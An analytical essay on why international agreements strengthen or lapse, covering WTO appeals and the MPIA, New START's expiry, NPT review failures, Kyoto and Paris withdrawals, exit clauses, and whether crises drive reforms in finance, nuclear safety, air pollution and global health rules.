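Under the GATT, a state that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling. Even so, Robert Hudec, an American trade lawyer, found that complaining states got at least part of what they wanted in about nine in ten well-founded complaints up to 1989. But governments blocked more rulings in the 1980s, and the United States increasingly punished trading partners on its own judgement. Many of those partners accepted binding rulings in 1995 partly to stop the United States from doing this.

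The World Trade Organization removed the veto and added the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven members, three of whom heard each appeal. A government that lost had to comply, offer compensation or face WTO-authorised retaliation. In 2003 the United States lifted its steel tariffs after losing an appeal, while the European Union was preparing duties on about $2 billion of American goods. This was a gain in depth, since an American president gave up protection he had wanted to keep.

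The World Trade Organization's appeals system was vulnerable because appointing a judge required every member's consent, although a ruling stood unless every member rejected it. The United States complained that the judges invented obligations, treated their own past rulings as binding and overran the 90-day limit for appeals. Many of these complaints arose from rulings against the way it calculated duties on underpriced imports. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of a South Korean judge in 2016, and the first Trump administration blocked every appointment. By 11 December 2019 only one judge remained, too few to hear an appeal. The Biden administration continued to block appointments.

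WTO members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, and because the appeals court has no judges, an appeal stays pending indefinitely. Trade lawyers call filing such an appeal "appealing into the void". Indonesia did it in December 2022, after losing a case the EU brought against its ban on exporting nickel ore. A losing state therefore has roughly the veto it had under the GATT, although panels still hear cases and some losers still comply. In June 2022 WTO ministers promised to work towards a fully functioning dispute settlement system by 2024, but the talks had no positive outcome, according to WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA*.

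### An appeals system for those who want one

Some WTO members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which took effect on 30 April 2020. Wolters Kluwer's *Three Years of the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement* explains that the MPIA relies on Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules, which allows arbitration. Its founders therefore didn't have to amend any treaty or ask the United States for permission.

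Participants in the WTO's interim appeal arrangement promise in advance to use arbitration for appeals against one another. After a panel shows both sides its ruling, a party that wants to appeal asks the panel to suspend its work. The case therefore never reaches the stage at which a party could block it by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear it. Instead, three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear the appeal. Their award binds both sides without a vote by the other WTO members, and the winner can ask to retaliate if the loser ignores it. The first award came in December 2022, in a dispute over Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe. *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (Pauwelyn, 2023) uses that award to explain the procedure.

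The arrangement began with 19 participants, counting the EU as one. Zhou reported in *China, EU join 19-member temporary global trade dispute system* that they included China, Canada and Brazil but not the United States, Britain, Japan or India. Japan joined later, as did Britain in June 2025. The British government's trade strategy at the time described "no immediate prospect" of an end to the impasse, according to *The UK Joins the MPIA* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2025). Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 participants in March 2026, or 61 if each EU country is counted separately. The participants repeated that they want a reformed system open to every WTO member.

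Alchempro's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement*, a trade-press report of an EU statement, put the participants' share of world trade at 59.5 per cent shortly before the last three joined. The arrangement protects a smaller share than that, because it applies only when both sides of a dispute have joined. If participants trade with everyone in proportion to each partner's share of world trade, about 35 per cent of world trade (0.595 squared) is between two participants.

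The MPIA also puts little pressure on outsiders. Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol lost trade in the controlled chemicals, but a country that stays out of the MPIA keeps its WTO membership and can still block a ruling against it by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. The participants have kept binding appeals among themselves, but they have no leverage over the United States, which ended them for everyone else.

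### From counting missiles to counting warheads

Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow hardened over about forty years, mainly through better verification. The agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites. The 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles added regular inspections, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. START I, signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range weapons. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), however, START II, signed in 1993, never took effect, and a further treaty, in force from 2003, had weaker monitoring than START I.

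New START, signed in 2010, let each side deploy 1,550 long-range warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that START I had assigned each launcher a fixed number of warheads, whereas the new treaty limited deployed warheads directly. For example, a missile that could carry ten warheads but carried four might have counted as ten under the old rules, but counted as four under the new ones. Satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile, so inspectors at a base chose one, and the host removed its nose cone to let them count. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design. By February 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons.

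New START's limits were not especially demanding. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*, Russia had 1,474 deployed warheads in March 2022, close to the limit, but only 526 deployed missiles and bombers, a quarter below the limit. The treaty's larger benefit may have been that each side knew what weapons the other had.

### How the limits lapsed

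The INF Treaty ended first. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, but Russia denied it. The United States gave the required six months' notice in February 2019 and withdrew in August. American officials also complained that the treaty did not limit China.

New START's inspections ended before its limits did. Russia and the United States stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and could not agree on how to resume them. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from its sites, saying its own inspectors lacked equal access to American sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it then refused inspections, data exchanges and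 meetings of the body that settled technical disputes, among other things. Russia promised to keep within the main limits, and the United States did the same.

Moscow and Washington disagreed about whether the suspension was legal. The US State Department called it "irresponsible and unlawful", according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. The Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued in its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) that American missile defences and other steps amounted to a material breach.

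New START expired on 5 February 2026 because its terms allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two presidents had used in February 2021, two days before the original expiry date. Russia had already ended most of the verification before the treaty expired. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep the limits voluntarily for at least another year, but the Russian ministry says that Washington never formally replied. The United States declined to keep the limits. Hours after the treaty expired, Donald Trump called it "badly negotiated" and asked for a modernised treaty instead, DW (2026) reported.

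### What has replaced New START

No binding limit has replaced New START. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Six months later there was no dialogue, according to a source quoted in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that the United States says it sent Russia and China detailed proposals early in the year. In late September Putin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

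Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but announced no agreement on weapons. Xi suggested regular high-level meetings and a crisis channel. Expectations had been low, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

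China is the main difficulty. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, so China wants them to make deep cuts before it accepts any limit. The United States worries about facing two large arsenals at once. If Russia and China each deployed 1,550 warheads, the United States would face 3,100 while limited to 1,550 itself. A two-party limit suited the United States and Russia better when no third country was close to reaching it.

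There is little public evidence that either side has moved far above the old limits. But each must now rely on its own intelligence, and military planners who cannot count the other side's warheads tend to assume the higher estimate.

### A treaty that survives its failed conferences

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has had similar political trouble but has kept its rules. Its members meet every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The chair revised his draft four times. The last version had dropped a call for a successor to New START, criticism of countries that expand their arsenals, and any mention of North Korea, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

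The final obstacle to agreement at the 2026 NPT Review Conference was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on keeping it. The association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each deadlocked over one regional issue, and wants future conferences to stop focusing on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament. Both explanations fit the 2026 draft, which lost much of its disarmament language before the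 dispute over Iran prevented its adoption.

The draft included a modest reform, seven paragraphs on improving the review process, which failed along with the rest of the text. The United States proposed adopting those paragraphs alone, and Japan agreed, but Russia opposed the idea and China called it selective. Under a consensus rule, a step that few members oppose on its merits can fail because others want to trade it for something else.

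Still, the treaty's duties remained in force, because members extended it indefinitely in 1995 and it needs no further agreement to continue. The next review is due in 2031.

### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol gave industrial countries binding emission limits for 2008 to 2012, about 5 per cent below 1990 levels on average. It also created an enforcement branch that could penalise states for exceeding their limits (Lawrence and Wong, 2017, *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement*). A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 per cent, and could not sell emission permits in the meantime. If it emitted 100 million tonnes too much, it would lose 130 million tonnes from its next allowance.

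The penalty had two gaps. A country negotiated its own next allowance, so it could ask for a more generous one to cancel the deduction. It could also leave the treaty. The United States, then the largest emitter, had never joined. Canada had promised to cut emissions to 6 per cent below 1990 levels, but by 2009 they were about 17 per cent above. A new government that disliked the treaty had taken office since ratification. In December 2011 it gave the required year's notice and said that staying would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on foreign permits. Canada was going to miss its target, and it left on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the target period ended.

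Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the Kyoto Protocol but refused new emissions limits for 2013 to 2020. The amendment containing those limits needed acceptance by three-quarters of the members and came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol suggests that stronger penalties are not the main thing treaties need. Kyoto's penalty applied only to members, so a government that expected to miss its target had a good reason to withdraw, and a heavier penalty would have strengthened that reason. The Montreal Protocol and the port rules for tankers avoided this problem by imposing costs on non-members too.

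### Paris and the American departures

The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped binding limits. Every party must submit a pledge to cut emissions and replace it every five years with a more ambitious one, after a joint review of overall progress. But no party is legally bound to meet its pledge. The United States insisted on this because President Obama could join without the Senate's approval only if the targets were voluntary.

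Lawrence and Wong accept that nothing stricter was politically possible at the time, but argue that the soft pledges made the agreement less effective. They propose hardening them later, through a decision by the parties or a declaration by willing states. They also consider whether binding pledges would have made it harder for the United States to leave, and conclude that with such pledges it would probably never have joined. The five-year cycle has not worked smoothly, since most governments missed the February 2025 deadline for new pledges.

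The drafters of the Paris Agreement tried to slow down a hostile government. A party could not give notice to leave in its first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would withdraw, but the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. President Biden rejoined, ending the absence after 107 days. By Trump's second term the three-year bar had expired, so he could give notice in January 2025, and the United States left again on 27 January 2026.

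That month he also ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and agreements, including the 1992 UN climate convention, under which both Kyoto and Paris were negotiated. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect a year after formal notice. A later president could find it harder to rejoin the Paris Agreement, which is open only to parties to the convention. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and American lawyers disagree about whether rejoining it would need another two-thirds vote.

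The American exit from the Paris Agreement has a fairly small direct effect on the climate. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries carried out all their pledges, and that the American exit would add about 0.1°C. That estimate cannot include the exit's effect on other governments' future pledges, which may matter more.

Canada left the Kyoto Protocol rather than face the consequences of missing a binding target, and the United States left the Paris Agreement although it imposed very few binding obligations. Soft pledges got the United States to take part for about nine years in total but did not keep it from leaving.

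### How much can an exit clause do?

Most treaties say how a member may leave. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) examines when and why states abandon their commitments, and argues that lawyers and political scientists had largely ignored the subject. A state may promise more in the first place if an exit clause allows it to leave later.

The length of notice also affects how much a government gains by leaving. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined exit clauses in 86 agreements, including their notice and waiting periods. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock, 2020) cites it for the idea that relatively long notice may reduce free riding. If a government expects to gain 10 a year by leaving and values each year's gain at nine-tenths of the previous year's, an immediate exit is worth 100 to it. A year's notice reduces that to 90, and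 four years' notice to about 66. Notice also gives other members time to respond. If a government cares only about gains within its own four-year term, a four-year delay, which is roughly what the Paris drafters achieved once, removes the whole benefit.

| What ended | Final legal step | Notice required |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's membership of Kyoto, 2012 | Withdrawal | One year |
| INF Treaty, 2019 | American withdrawal | Six months |
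| WTO appeals, 2019 | The United States refused consent to new judges | None |
| US membership of Paris, 2020 | Withdrawal | One year, after a three-year bar |
| New START, 2026 | Expiry after its only extension | None |
| US membership of Paris, 2026 | Withdrawal | One year |

Notice periods for withdrawal did not protect WTO appeals or New START, because both could end without anyone withdrawing. WTO appeals could continue only if governments agreed on appointments, and New START's limits only if they agreed on a new treaty or promise. A government could end either by declining to agree, which attracts less attention than withdrawing. Negotiators may prefer an expiry date because they don't know how the balance of power will change, and without one they might have agreed on less. But if a rule needs renewal, the government that likes it least can block it each time.

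### How often do international organisations die?

These losses are not rare. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 and found that more than a third no longer existed by 2015. They ended at high rates around the two world wars. Some merged and others, such as the League of Nations, had successors, so an organisation's rules may survive its end.

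Some institutions stop working without closing. Julia Gray judged that about 52 per cent of the regional economic organisations she studied were functioning, 38 per cent were "zombies" that still existed but made little progress towards their aims, and 10 per cent were dead. The WTO's appeals court would count as a zombie, since its legal basis is intact but it has no judges.

Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra found that organisations with larger staffs tend to last longer. This may be because officials can find new tasks and allies when governments lose interest, or because governments give more staff to organisations they already value. New START had only a commission that met twice a year, and the meetings ended when Russia stopped attending.

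### Did success undo these agreements, or a shift in power?

Some international lawyers argue that successful institutions change the bargaining that created them. After 1945 a few rich countries could offer access to their markets in return for acceptance of their rules. Suppose the rules cost a country 5 a year and the access is worth 8, so the country joins. If trade then makes it and its neighbours richer, it finds other customers, and the same access may be worth only 3, less than the rules cost. Better enforcement also makes the rules more burdensome for members that never liked them. A state has more to gain from leaving if it expects the others to keep obeying. And a leading power that used to focus on its own gains may begin to worry about whether a rival gained more.

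This fits the trade case well. The Appellate Body provoked American opposition because its rulings had consequences. Under the GATT, the United States could have blocked individual rulings it disliked without attacking the system. The WTO removed that option, so the United States turned against the Appellate Body itself. Downs had suggested that governments kept GATT penalties low so that they could break a rule in an emergency, and later events make that choice look wiser than it did in 1995. China's rapid growth after it joined the WTO in 2001 also made American politicians more concerned with relative gains.

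The argument fits the other cases less well. New START's success did not cause China to expand its arsenal, and Kyoto neither caused nor limited the economic growth that made China the largest emitter of greenhouse gases.

Realist scholars, who see treaties mainly as reflections of power, would say that China's rise and Russia's hostility to the West explain all three losses, and that no treaty design would have prevented them. The American block on appointing WTO judges, which continued under three presidents from both parties, supports this view, as does Russia's suspension of New START while the treaty was still in force. But changes in power alone would not explain why the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rules lasted through the same years with the same hostile governments as members, or why the United States left the Paris Agreement, rejoined and left again as its presidents changed.

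A longer notice period or a different voting rule probably would not have kept the United States committed to the WTO court. If members had appointed judges by majority, Washington might have ignored the rulings or left the organisation. But the other members could have kept the court running without a break, instead of rebuilding part of it as the MPIA. Better design can protect the remaining members of a large agreement when one member changes its mind.

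When one party leaves a two-party treaty, there are no remaining members to protect. If New START had had no expiry date, the inspections that Russia had stopped would not have resumed as a result, but the treaty's warhead limits would still have been legally binding in February 2026 unless one of the two governments had openly withdrawn.

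## Does strengthening a treaty require a crisis?

Governments may want to rebuild strict agreements that they have let lapse, and many other agreements have never been strict. A common view is that governments accept tougher rules mainly after a disaster. Some people think governments can make substantial progress in ordinary years, while others think small reforms achieve too little at any time.

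### The argument that rules follow disasters

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that binding global rules on artificial intelligence may become possible only after a crisis. The United States and China each want to stay ahead, international bodies lack the power to enforce anything, and private companies hold most of the relevant information. A crisis could change this because it makes the consequences of inaction worse, shortens deadlines and lets officials bypass people who would normally block a decision. The opportunity is brief, since attention soon moves elsewhere. Wilkinson and colleagues don't welcome a crisis, and they call preparing for one a second-best approach.

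The financial crisis of 2007–08 is their main example of success. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at about the same time, so their governments had similar reasons to cooperate. Officials in finance ministries and central banks already had emergency powers and knew one another. The G20, a group of large economies, became the main forum for economic policy, and a new Financial Stability Board replaced a weaker forum.

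Regulators also agreed new bank capital rules, known as Basel III. Capital is the owners' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The old international standard required banks to hold capital of the best quality worth 2 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. Basel III raised this to 7 per cent, and more for the largest banks. The 7 per cent includes a buffer that a bank can use in bad times.

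Regulators agreed the main package of Basel standards in 2010, two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. They could move fast partly because the standards are not a treaty, and each country puts them into its own law. The urgency then faded, and regulators finished the last part of the package only in 2017. Britain has postponed most of that part until January 2027. Wilkinson and colleagues add that poorer countries, which also suffered in the crisis, had little say in the new rules.

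The next case is WannaCry, malicious software that locked files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. A researcher stopped it that evening by buying a web address. The attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards. But it led to very little international regulation, because no international body had authority over the problem or a plan for it.

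Chatham House uses COVID-19 as its example of failure. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths during the pandemic range from 19 to 36 million. Yet governments mostly acted alone, competed for vaccines and blamed one another. From these cases, Chatham House draws four conditions for a productive crisis: the harm falls on all the major powers, capable institutions already exist, people agree on what happened, and someone has the authority to act quickly.

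Most of the paper's advice is about preparing for a crisis. Governments should draft treaties in advance, settling the main duties and leaving other parts for negotiators to add or remove to suit the emergency. They should also agree beforehand on "red lines", meaning risks they will not accept, and set up private channels like the Moscow–Washington hotline that followed the Cuban missile crisis. For AI in particular, Wilkinson and colleagues want public safety institutes to have a formal role in emergencies, and developers to build in ways to shut systems down.

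This advice seems sound, but the three cases can't show that a crisis is necessary, because all three are crises. Testing that would require also looking for treaties that were strengthened without one. An example that Wilkinson and colleagues use to show the value of a draft treaty suggests this can happen. The amendment on HFCs was ready years before governments adopted it in Kigali in 2016, and no disaster made them adopt it.

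Waiting for a crisis also works only if the first one is small enough to learn from. Suppose a technology has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a serious but limited accident, and a 1 per cent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The catastrophe then has about a one in six chance of happening first.

### Small steps, and the case against them

Richard Lennane, who used to head the support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention, defends piecemeal reform of weapons treaties. He argues mainly that such reform is feasible, because willing states can go ahead without needing a consensus, which any one government could block.

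Under the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, France invited experts from other countries in 2013 to review how it carried out its duties, including at its laboratories. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg later held a joint review, and Germany, Morocco and Georgia organised visits or reviews. None of them needed permission from the other members. These exercises can teach governments how to inspect a laboratory without exposing its secrets, which was one of the main points of dispute when the inspection protocol failed in 2001. But a state with a secret weapons programme won't volunteer for a review, so this kind of reform mainly builds trust among states that already comply.

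Adam Day, a researcher at the United Nations University, is much less satisfied with small steps. Day (2024) complains in *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to ‘Human Proof’* that reform has become an "incremental series of fixes" that deal with immediate problems and add layers of bureaucracy. He thinks the resulting system cannot handle risks that spread from one field to another, such as a climate shock that causes food shortages and then wars.

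Day blames this partly on human psychology. People prefer the present to the future, judge risks by what they remember, and don't care a thousand times more about a harm that is a thousand times larger. Politicians also rush from one emergency to the next and forget the last one. For that reason he doesn't expect much from crises either. After the 2008 crash, he argues, governments mostly tried to restore the old financial system, and so kept some of its worst features. He and Chatham House disagree about this event. Banks hold more capital than they did, but Day wants a different financial system, which higher capital requirements don't provide.

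His alternatives include warning systems that react when a danger passes a set level, and ways to isolate a failing part of a system before it damages the rest, as banks and computer networks sometimes do. He also wants more varied groups of people to take part in decisions and suggests recognising the rights of future generations. He regards a world government as out of reach.

Some of these ideas are compatible with gradual reform. Day praises designs that put human laziness to good use, such as registering people as organ donors unless they opt out. Treaties with tacit acceptance rely on similar inertia. His later work is also closer to gradualism. In *Complexity as a Catalyst*, a paper for the United Nations University, Sharpe and Day (2025) reject the assumption that national interests are fixed and suggest that better feedback loops can drive change without worldwide cooperation at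 the outset. The limits on CFCs and the development of substitutes reinforced each other in this way.

Day's criticism is strongest when small steps fail to keep up with the danger, or when they treat connected risks separately. It is weaker as a guide to action, because a transformation also requires governments to agree, and to agree to much more at once.

### Which steps followed a shock?

The table lists ten of the hardening steps in the fields covered so far. A shock is a sudden, visible event that drew attention to the problem, and the delay is the time from that event to the agreement.

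| Step | Date agreed | Preceding shock | Delay | Already under negotiation before the shock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance for oil tankers | November 1969 | Torrey Canyon spill, March 1967 | 2 years 8 months | No |
| Wider equipment rules for tankers | February 1978 | Tanker accidents off the United States, from December 1976 | 1 year 2 months | Partly; a 1973 treaty had a narrower rule |
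| First limits on CFCs | September 1987 | Discovery of the ozone hole, May 1985 | 2 years 4 months | Yes |
| Inspections under the INF Treaty | December 1987 | None | – | Talks began in 1981 |
| Binding WTO rulings | April 1994 | None | – | Talks began in 1986 |
| Test ban with a monitoring network | September 1996 | None | – | Technical work began in 1976 |
| Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections | May 1997 | Discovery of Iraq's secret programme, 1991 | About 6 years | No |
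| Compulsory aviation audits | October 1998 | Crash near New York, January 1990 | 8 years 9 months | No |
| Reserve for the EU carbon market | 2015 | None, although permit prices had slumped | – | Proposed in 2014 |
| Limits on HFCs | October 2016 | None | – | Proposed in 2009 |

Half of these ten steps happened without a preceding shock, so a crisis is not strictly necessary. The exact proportion means little, because the steps come from fields that are famous for their agreements, and deciding whether a shock led to a step sometimes took judgement. For instance, the crash near New York was at most a distant cause of the common audits, since the American assessments came in between.

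A shock that came before an agreement may also have had nothing to do with it. If shocks in some field happen at random, once every ten years on average, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one occurred in the five years before any given date. Many agreements would therefore probably follow a crisis by coincidence. A change in what governments were asking for would be better evidence that a shock had an effect. There is such evidence for the Torrey Canyon spill, since governments were not negotiating compulsory insurance before it.

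Preparation seems to shorten the delay. For the two steps where negotiators already had a draft or a narrower rule, they reached agreement within about two and a half years of the shock. The other three steps took from almost three to almost nine years. This fits Chatham House's advice, although five cases are very few and the steps also differed in difficulty.

Two of the steps taken without a shock still followed major political changes. The INF Treaty came after Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in the Soviet Union, and the test ban came after the end of the Cold War. Such changes can open up negotiations just as a disaster can, and reformers have about as little control over them. The carbon reserve and the HFC limits are better evidence for patient reform, because neither depended on a change of that kind.

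The table also leaves out crises after which governments did nothing. For example, the anthrax letters of 2001 did not revive the talks on biological weapons inspections. Three further cases, from air pollution, nuclear safety and public health, include some of the outcomes missing from the table.

### Cleaner air in Europe without a sudden disaster

In the late 1960s the Swedish scientist Svante Odén argued that sulphur from foreign chimneys was making Scandinavian lakes acidic and killing their fish. Britain and West Germany, both large polluters, doubted his claim. Several western European countries then measured the pollution together from 1972 to 1977 and confirmed that it crossed borders in large amounts.

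Governments on both sides of the Iron Curtain signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in 1979. It committed them only to "endeavour to limit" pollution, as far as possible. The Soviet Union wanted an agreement with the West for diplomatic reasons, and the weak wording made it easy for reluctant governments to join.

The convention adopted a shared monitoring programme, EMEP. Its stations sample air and rain, and its scientists combine the results with weather records and national emissions figures to estimate, for example, how much of the sulphur that falls on Norway comes from Britain. A government that denied responsibility had to dispute figures that its own scientists had helped to produce. In 1984 the parties agreed to share the programme's costs, which gave it a steady income.

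Stricter rules followed in stages. The 1985 sulphur protocol required each member to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed its borders, by 30 per cent from the 1980 level by 1993. Britain, Poland and the United States refused to join. Later protocols covered nitrogen oxides, volatile organic compounds (which help form smog), heavy metals and persistent organic pollutants.

A second sulphur protocol, agreed in 1994, replaced the equal cuts with cuts that varied by country. Scientists estimated each area's critical load, the amount of acid it can absorb without lasting damage. Negotiators aimed to close 60 per cent of the gap between actual pollution and that level. For a forest that could absorb 20 units a year but received 100, the aim was to remove 48 of the 80 excess units. A computer model calculated where in Europe cuts would achieve this most cheaply. Germany accepted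 a cut of 83 per cent by 2000, Britain 50 per cent and Spain 35 per cent. Britain had refused the equal cut in 1985 but joined this protocol, which fits Gilligan's argument that unequal duties can let an agreement gain both members and depth.

No single accident explains this history, but alarm over West Germany's forests did matter. In 1981 and 1982 newspapers there reported that the forests were dying. The government, which had opposed international limits, began to support them in 1982 and soon ordered power stations to clean their smoke. German industry then had a reason to want equally strict rules for its competitors. The forests turned out to be healthier than people had feared, so a perceived crisis may have been enough to change Germany's position. Even so, the convention and the monitoring were already in place when the government changed its position.

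The treaty's own effect on pollution is harder to establish. Members of the 1985 protocol together cut their sulphur emissions by more than half by 1993, well beyond the target. A 2005 study by the political scientists Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova found larger cuts among members than non-members, but no clear effect of the protocol after accounting for differences between the two groups. Many members had probably planned to cut anyway. EU law, cheaper gas and the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe also reduced emissions. The case is therefore good evidence that states can keep tightening an agreement without a disaster, but weaker evidence that the early steps changed what they did.

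### A nuclear accident that failed to change the treaty

The Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 led to two treaties within five months. One requires governments to warn others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other organises emergency help. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the disaster with overcoming Cold War resistance. But the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so negotiators had something to work from. The new duties also placed very little burden on governments.

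Governments then took until 1994 to agree on the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers how countries run their power stations. It sets general principles and requires members to report to one another, but has no penalties.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted an action plan six months later, but its measures were voluntary.

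Switzerland proposed a binding change in December 2013. It would have required designers of new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time. Operators would have had to apply the same aims when deciding on improvements to existing plants, which was the expensive part because many reactors were decades old.

The parties met in Vienna in February 2015 to decide on the amendment. The United States, which had about a hundred reactors, led the opposition. It argued that ratification would take years and leave countries under different rules. The objection about delay was reasonable, since the amendment needed ratification by three-quarters of the parties and would then bind only those that had accepted it. Supporters of the amendment suspected that the United States mainly wanted to avoid the cost of altering old plants. The parties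 instead adopted the Vienna Declaration, which has similar aims but is not legally binding.

Fukushima met several of Chatham House's conditions. The accident was undeniable, a specialised agency existed, and engineers had authority in the field. But the harm fell mostly on Japan, and a government with old reactors could argue that its own plants did not face tsunamis.

The European Union wrote comparable aims into binding law in July 2014. It already had a directive on nuclear safety and could revise it by a qualified majority, without asking national parliaments to ratify a treaty. This easier procedure is one reason the same accident led to a binding rule in the EU but only a declaration internationally. EU members were also more willing to accept the rule.

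### Health rules after two epidemics

The International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report and handle outbreaks, have an unusual amendment procedure. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) can adopt changes at their annual assembly, and each change then binds every country that does not reject it in time. This resembles tacit acceptance, except that objectors cannot stop the change from binding other countries.

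By the 1990s the regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The assembly ordered a revision in 1995, after plague in India and Ebola in what was then Zaire, but progress was slow. In late 2002 a new disease, SARS, appeared in southern China, where officials concealed it for months. It spread to more than two dozen countries and killed almost 800 people.

The World Health Assembly adopted much broader regulations in May 2005, less than two years after the SARS outbreak ended, and they took effect in June 2007, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* from Bahrain's Ministry of Health. They cover any serious health threat, whatever its cause. They also let WHO act on reports from sources other than governments, which addresses the kind of concealment that happened with SARS. The revision had been under way for about seven years when SARS appeared, so the epidemic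 sped up an existing reform.

COVID-19 was far worse but led to smaller and slower changes in the regulations. The assembly adopted amendments in June 2024, more than four years after WHO declared an international emergency. MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) reports that the amendments let WHO declare a "pandemic emergency", a new highest level of alert. An alert encourages governments to act but does not force them to.

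South Centre (2025), a research body for developing countries, reports that governments had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments or enter a reservation, and that the changes bound the others from 19 September. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). Policy Circle, an Indian policy website, counts eleven rejections among 196 parties. If that is right, the new rules bind about 94 per cent of the parties, and none of those governments had to ratify them.

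An earlier, less noticed amendment helped. In 2022, the assembly adopted a United States proposal to cut the time before future amendments take effect from two years to one. Reforming the amendment procedure attracts little opposition because it places no immediate burden on anyone, but it speeds up every later amendment.

### The pandemic treaty that nobody can sign yet

Governments also wanted a new treaty to address the unequal supply of vaccines during COVID-19. After three years of talks, a committee of the World Health Assembly approved the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full assembly adopted it the next day (CIDRAP, *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*).

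The agreement is broad but soft. Deol, Hannon and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, report that negotiators replaced the word "compliance" with "monitoring implementation". For now, members would only have to submit periodic reports, and a later conference would decide how to check them. Deol and colleagues doubt that self-reporting by governments is enough, since the main self-assessment under the health regulations is easy to manipulate. They recommend designing independent monitoring before the treaty takes effect.

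The treaty needs 60 ratifications, but governments can't even sign it yet. They left the hardest subject, how to share dangerous germs and the products that come from studying them, for a later annex. WHO calls adopting the annex critical for opening the agreement for signature. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and the assembly gave them another year.

The dispute is about what a country should receive for sharing a virus. Scientists need its genetic sequence quickly to develop a vaccine, as they did in January 2020. Poorer countries fear that they will share the data and then wait for the vaccine, as they did during COVID-19. Developing countries therefore want users to sign contracts that tie access to benefits when they obtain the material, according to *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account from the advocacy group Third World Network.

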